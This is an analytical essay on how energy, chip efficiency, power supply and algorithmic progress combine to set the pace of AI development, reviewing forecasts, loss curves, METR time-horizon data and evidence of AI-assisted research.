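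Economists call the opposite outcome a rebound. In 1865, William Stanley Jevons observed that better steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power worth using for more purposes. Suppose that the energy and cost of a task both fall by a factor of $f$, and that people respond by running $f^{\eta}$ times as many tasks. Total energy use then changes by a factor of

$$f^{\eta} \times \frac{1}{f} = f^{\,\eta-1}$$

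Total energy use falls if $\eta$ is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. AI-focused data centres used 50 percent more electricity in 2025. With a tenfold gain in efficiency, that implies 15 times as much AI work and an $\eta$ of about 1.2.

Lower costs explain only part of that increase. Major AI companies reported that their active users roughly tripled over the past year, so work per user rose about fivefold. Models also became able to do new things, such as long coding tasks. The IEA notes that these new uses can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

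The shortage of power strengthens the effect. A company that has waited years for a one-gigawatt connection will use all of it, so if its new chips are twice as efficient, it will install twice as much computing. Epoch AI projects that Shackelford will do about twice as much computing per megawatt as Abilene. Shackelford will also have 1.7 times as much IT power.

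## Forecasts that rest on hardware limits, and how they have fared

For more than a decade, some researchers have argued that the cost of computation would soon hold AI back. By December 2026 no slowdown was visible, and on several measures AI improved faster that year than before. Some of these forecasts still have time to come true. Others were right about rising costs but underestimated how much companies would spend or how quickly methods would improve.

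### The four factors

Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. For a training run of length $t$,

$$C_{\text{eff}} = P \times t \times \eta \times u \times A$$

where $P$ is power, $\eta$ is the chips' peak FLOP per joule, $u$ is utilization, and $A$ is how many times less computation the method needs than an older reference method.

The factors multiply, so their growth rates do too. Suppose that each year power doubles, chips become 1.4 times as efficient, and algorithms become three times as efficient, while utilization and the length of runs stay constant. Effective compute then grows 8.4-fold a year.

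| What keeps improving | Growth per year | Time to grow a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| Power, chips and algorithms | 8.4 times | 2.2 years |
| Power and algorithms | 6 times | 2.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 4.2 times | 3.2 years |
| Algorithms only | 3 times | 4.2 years |

In this example, a hundredfold gain arrives about five months later if chip efficiency stops improving. If power also stops growing, the gain takes almost twice as long as it would with everything improving.

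The illustration leaves out longer training runs. Training computation has grown fivefold a year, but power and chips account for only a factor of 2.8. Epoch AI estimates that a third of the growth came from longer runs. If so, they added a factor of about 1.7 a year, which accounts for most of the difference. But at that rate a three-month run becomes a one-year run in 2.6 years, and the chips and methods used in a one-year run are out of date by the time it finishes.

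A developer who needs a model by a fixed date can start training early, or wait for better equipment and methods and train for less time. If everything fixed at the start of training improves at a continuous rate $g$, the result of a run of length $t$ is proportional to $t\,e^{-gt}$, which is largest at $t = 1/g$. With 8.4-fold yearly growth, $g$ is about 2.1 and the best length is 5.6 months. If only algorithms improve, the best length is 11 months. Slower hardware progress therefore makes longer runs worthwhile, which recovers a little of the lost growth.

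### Current estimates of each factor

The 2026 evidence gives these yearly factors, with utilization the least certain:

| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Peak FLOP per joule | 1.15 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Utilization | 0.9 | 1 | 1.15 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.9 | 3 | 4 |
| Effective compute | 3 | 7.6 | 14 |

For power, the low value is the 2025 growth in electricity use by AI-focused data centres, and the high value is the growth in the power of the largest training runs. The middle value comes from chip sales. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Dividing by 1.4 to account for efficiency gains gives 1.8-fold annual growth in power.

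The low value for chips is TSMC's pace of manufacturing improvement, and the high value is Nvidia's record since 2017, which depended heavily on shorter number formats. Utilization could double from 20 to 40 percent over five years, a factor of 1.15 a year. It could also fall if developers spend more on reinforcement learning, which uses chips less fully.

The four factors are unlikely to all be at the low end or all at the high end, so the range of 3 to 14 is wider than it needs to be. At the middle values, chip efficiency accounts for about a sixth of the growth on a logarithmic scale, power for three tenths, and algorithms for more than half. The algorithmic estimate is therefore the most important number in the table, and one of the hardest to measure.

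### How fast algorithms improve

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, compares three estimates of how fast algorithms improve. Epoch AI found that the training computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about threefold a year from the falling prices of open models, after removing the part of the fall due to cheaper hardware.

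An experiment points to a lower figure. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models with different pairings of recipe and text, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, newer text gave the same performance with 12 times less computation, and newer recipes with 3.7 times less. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

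These runs were about a hundred million times smaller than GPT-6 Astra's, so the result may not hold at that scale. Patel and Han think carefully filtered text matters less for large models, which have room for more low-quality text. On the other hand, they suspect that better model designs helped mainly by making large runs possible, for example by keeping training stable on huge clusters, a benefit that an experiment at $10^{19}$ FLOP can't measure.

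Some estimates are higher than fourfold. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies. If the rumours were right and everything else took its middle value, effective compute would grow about 25-fold a year.

### The forecast of 2020

Neil Thompson and colleagues made the best-known forecast of this kind in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020). They collected results from more than a thousand papers on tasks such as classifying images and translating text, and estimated how error fell as computation rose.

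Statistical theory suggests that cutting error by a factor of $k$ takes about $k^2$ times as many examples. If the model's size has to grow in proportion to the examples, training takes $k^4$ times the computation, so halving the error takes 16 times the computation. In a 2021 magazine article, Thompson and his co-authors estimated that image classification had in practice required about $k^9$ times the computation, or roughly 500 times as much to halve the error. They calculated that reaching 5 percent error on the standard ImageNet test would cost about $100 billion. They concluded that progress along current lines was becoming unsustainable and that further progress would need much more efficient methods.

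The study's prediction that costs would rise steeply was correct. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, and that the cost of training is rising 3.5-fold a year. Companies paid costs that the study had presented as close to unaffordable, because language models proved useful for far more than the narrow tasks it covered. Methods also became more efficient. At threefold a year, six years of algorithmic progress cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 700.

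The forecast was conditional, so the progress since 2020 doesn't refute it. Its weakness was that it relied on the computation needed to halve the error on one image test, which was a poor guide to what else developers could do with the same computation.

### Dettmers's deadlines

Tim Dettmers has made hardware arguments about AI since at least 2015, when he published a blog post subtitled "Why the Singularity Is Nowhere Near". He estimated that the brain does about 10²¹ operations a second, far more than any computer at the time. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, now has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per H100, its total capacity is about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

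Reaching Dettmers's estimate proves little, because nobody knows whether it is correct. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, uses 10²⁴ FLOP for everything a person learns in a lifetime. Spread over thirty years, that is about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, a millionth of Dettmers's estimate.

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he gave scaling a much shorter deadline of one or perhaps two more years. He argued that steady progress takes exponentially growing resources, and that better GPUs would no longer supply them.

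One year of that window has passed. During that year, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra in the largest run with a published estimate, and Nvidia's Rubin improved on Blackwell at inference. The second year looks feasible too. On today's Blackwell chips, at 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilization, a 90-day run five times the size of Astra's would need about 1.2 gigawatts, roughly what the Abilene campus can draw at full load.

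After that, the deadline becomes more plausible. Another fivefold step would take five campuses of Abilene's size and cost about $156 billion. Better chips might halve that, and companies could spread the work over several sites or train for longer. Still, fivefold annual growth could well end around 2028, but the cause would be money and construction, and algorithms would keep improving even as training computation grew more slowly.

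Dettmers's own work is an example of gains that need little hardware. *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (Dettmers, 2026) describes a model with 8 billion parameters that solved almost none of the problems on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. The model often misspelled the names of functions it tried to look up. Matching its requests to the nearest real name raised its score to 7 percent, and closing the tags it left open raised it to 14 percent. Similar changes brought it to 24 percent, close to what the much larger GPT-4o scored with the tools of the time.

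He also writes that research on compression and other efficiency methods has reached diminishing returns, which fits his view of chips. He moved to coding agents in 2024 for this reason and found larger gains there.

### Forethought's distance to the limits

Forethought asked how far AI could go instead of when it would stop. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) is a self-described rough note that gives the room for improvement in powers of ten:

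| Source of growth | Room left | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 12 | Human learning, plus better data and designs than the brain's |
| Chips of the present kind | about 2 | The 200-fold estimate for CMOS |
| Chips near the Landauer limit | about 6 | 10 bits erased per operation |
| More chips, powered on Earth | about 5 | 100 times AI's share of electricity, 3,000 times the energy supply |

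The software figure starts from a guess that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP, 100,000 times as much as a human lifetime of learning. Forethought counted that gap as five powers of ten of possible improvement, and added another four to ten powers of ten because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution didn't optimise brains for it.

GPT-6 Astra's training used about a hundredth of the predicted computation. By Forethought's method, that puts the gap to human learning at about three orders of magnitude and reduces the total room for software improvement from 12 orders of magnitude to about 10. Both estimates are uncertain because they rely on the assumption that one operation in GPT-6 is as useful as one in a brain, and because the model can do many things that no person can.

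Forethought's estimate that chips could become about six powers of ten more efficient looks too generous. It assumes that each operation erases 10 bits at the Landauer limit, which gives $3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP per joule, about three million times present efficiency. But a reliable switch needs about a hundred times the Landauer energy, which removes two of those six powers of ten, and the energy used by the wires removes more.

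These figures suggest that physics leaves much more room for improvement in software than in present-day chips, so a forecast based on chips alone covers the smaller part of the possible improvement. They don't predict how fast that improvement will come. If software improved threefold a year, a 10-billion-fold improvement would take 21 years and a trillion-fold improvement would take 25.

### OpenAI's loss history

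The best new evidence on training comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), in which OpenAI's chief scientist published how well the company's models, going back to GPT-3.5, predicted text after pretraining. The measure is log-perplexity, another name for loss. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code that was kept out of training.

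From 2022 to early 2026, loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model that produced groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, GPT-4 gave the correct next token a typical probability of $e^{-0.91}$, or 40 percent, and the later model gave it 47 percent.

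A sevenfold acceleration is hard to reconcile with the idea that scaling had stopped producing gains by the end of 2025. Under the loss power law, steady growth in effective compute makes loss fall more slowly each year, so the acceleration needs some explanation.

The data don't show how much of the explanation is hardware. Reducible loss falls roughly as $C^{-1/6}$, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the loss on this sample is irreducible. The answer changes the result enormously:

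| Assumed irreducible loss | Growth in effective compute needed to go from 0.91 to 0.76 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 times |
| 0.3 | 5.4 times |
| 0.5 | 15 times |
| 0.6 | 53 times |

Fivefold yearly growth in physical computation multiplies it by 125 in three years. More chips and power could therefore account for the whole fall in loss since GPT-4, but so could better methods with hardly any more chips. A loss curve alone can't show how much each contributed, and it contains no information about FLOP per joule.

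Part of the acceleration may be a one-time catch-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. If so, the slow years were an anomaly, and loss will soon fall more slowly again.

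That explanation fits the timing well. Hardware may also have contributed, because OpenAI trained Astra on the newer 72-GPU systems. Some also doubt the measurement. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, and he says the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artifact. However, a change of tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o would not explain a bend in 2026.

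Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in reply to Pachocki's. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open reasoning models with the same loss after pretraining. Their scores on a combined index of benchmarks still rose about half as fast (35 to 75 percent) as those of the best open models. Much of what users notice therefore comes from later training and longer reasoning, which loss doesn't measure.

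### Time horizons and benchmark indexes

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that horizons on mostly software tasks now double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

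The doubling time of METR's AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

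*METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, forecast that growth in this trend would slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning took up more of the spending on computation. The reasoning is sound, because if reinforcement learning goes from 4 to 25 percent of a run, its computation grows sixfold on top of the growth of the whole run, and its share cannot grow sixfold again. But the post put the doubling time at about 3.5 months, and METR's November figure is almost the same. The slowdown had not begun by November, though the forecast also covers 2027.

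Broader indexes show a less dramatic change. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI. Its growth has been steady, with no bend in 2026 like the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures, that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens.

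The gains are also uneven. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth, based on the WeirdML test, rose at a constant rate. In that test, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

Time horizons don't hold energy constant, so they are incomplete evidence about hardware limits. A model that works through a 27-hour task may use far more tokens than one that handles a one-hour task, so a rising horizon could reflect better efficiency or greater energy use. The trend does show that developers have so far found other ways to make up for any improvements that chips failed to deliver.

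### Do better algorithms need more computation?

Scarce power could slow progress in algorithms as well as hardware, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need chips. If algorithms instead improved threefold a year regardless of hardware, scarce power could slow AI only to a limited extent.

The energy needed to test an idea depends on the scale at which it starts to work. The largest run in Patel and Han's experiment, at $10^{19}$ FLOP, takes about seven hours on an H100 at 40 percent utilization and uses about 10 kilowatt-hours. Thousands of such runs would use only tens of megawatt-hours. An idea that shows its value only at $10^{25}$ FLOP takes about 10 gigawatt-hours to test once.

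Davidson illustrates the problem with invented numbers. A mixture of experts might save a tenth of the computation at $10^{20}$ FLOP but three quarters of it at $10^{25}$. The gain measured a few years later looks large if training runs keep growing. If they stop, developers don't get most of that gain, and the algorithmic factor falls along with the hardware factors.

The size of the correction depends on how companies measure progress. In another of Davidson's examples, a company's 2026 model uses $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and last year's algorithms would have needed $10^{26}$ to match it, a gain of about 3.3. If the company instead trains the new algorithms with last year's $10^{25}$ FLOP, the old ones would have needed $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ to match the result, a gain of 2.5. Davidson concludes that the correction is small if companies compare models at least once a year. At a yearly gain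 of 2.5 instead of 3, a hundredfold gain from algorithms alone would take five years instead of 4.2.

Davidson's larger question is whether AI could keep speeding up its own development with a fixed stock of chips. He describes it with the ratio

$$r = \frac{\text{growth rate of algorithmic efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research inputs}}$$

If $r$ is above 1, each improvement in AI researchers produces a larger one and progress accelerates, whereas diminishing returns prevent this acceleration if $r$ is below 1. Estimating $r$ is hard because research depends on both researchers and computing power, which have grown together for years, and nobody has yet observed one growing quickly while the other stayed fixed.

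Suppose the pace of research is proportional to the square root of the product of research labour and computation for experiments. Ten times the labour with the same computation then makes research about 3.2 times as fast. The gain is smaller if labour substitutes for experiments less well than this formula assumes. AI systems that do research also run on the same chips as the experiments, so a company short of power can add more of them only by running fewer experiments.

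### AI that improves its own software and hardware

The most detailed evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on internal Anthropic data, surveys and interviews with about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) summarises its findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain it. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the acceleration.

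If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the yearly factor would rise from 3 to $3^2 = 9$, slightly above the 8.4 in the opening example. That would make up for a complete stop in both chips and power, but the evidence is too weak to count on it. METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and the figure falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. At 1.4, the yearly factor would be 4.7. METR also measured the abilities of models, which depend on more than algorithmic efficiency, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

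*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running LessWrong thread, offers a competing explanation. It notes that progress in OpenAI's models sped up by a factor of about two in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that progress in Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Both companies may have gone through the same one-time change at different dates. If so, AI assistance explains less of the acceleration than METR thinks, and a second doubling is less likely.

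METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this as a sign that AI could largely take over its own development within about a year. However, a shortage of computation for experiments might appear only after AI has made every other part of research much easier.

When AI improves hardware, the benefits arrive more slowly than when it improves software. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system in which language models write and test programs, found a scheduling method that recovered 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity. It also cut the training time of a Gemini model by 1 percent and simplified a circuit for a future TPU. Google could use the software changes on machines it already owned, but it couldn't use the simpler circuit until the next chip was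 built.

These savings are tiny compared with efficiency growth of 40 percent a year, though newer models could probably find larger ones. But AI can speed up chip design much more easily than the construction of factories and power plants.

### Three effects of scarce energy

An energy shortage can slow the growth of training, make AI more expensive to use, or reduce the number of companies that can compete. Forecasts often treat these effects as one, although each can happen without the others.

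Growth in training compute is the least exposed to a power limit, because a company whose total power stops growing can still give a larger share to its next training run for a while. Once that share reaches its limit, effective compute still grows 4.2-fold a year under the opening example's factors. The leading models keep improving, but each large step takes about one and a half times as long.

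Users would feel a shortage sooner. A data centre drawing one gigawatt uses 24 GWh a day. That is enough for 100 billion chat prompts at Google's figure of 0.24 Wh each, or 160 million prompts to a coding agent at Hausfather's estimate of 150 Wh each. A company with a fixed supply would have to raise prices, limit use or send more work to small models. Electricity is a small part of the cost, so users would mostly be paying for scarce capacity, and few people might be able to afford AI for much of the work it could do.

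The third effect is already under way, driven as much by the cost of hardware as by energy. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys 49 percent more chip performance each year, but training computation grows much faster, so the cost of a leading model rises 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, it would be 525 times as high after five years. Meta's Hyperion site should have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, more than twice that of Colossus 2. Few organisations can pay for such sites or get enough power to run them.

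Smaller organisations can still follow the leader, some years behind. As algorithms improve and chips get cheaper, a fixed budget buys about 4.5 times as much effective compute each year as the year before. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget could therefore match today's leading model in about three years if the methods become public, though the leader would have advanced by then. If chips stopped getting cheaper, matching that model would take 4.2 years.

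Fine-tuning costs much less. Dettmers's team at the Allen Institute for AI had 32 GPUs, and later 96, when it developed a way to adapt a 32-billion-parameter model to a company's own code in a couple of GPU-days. But the method relies on examples written by larger open models, which other organisations trained at far greater expense. If energy or other costs made those models too expensive to give away, small teams would lose much of what they build on.
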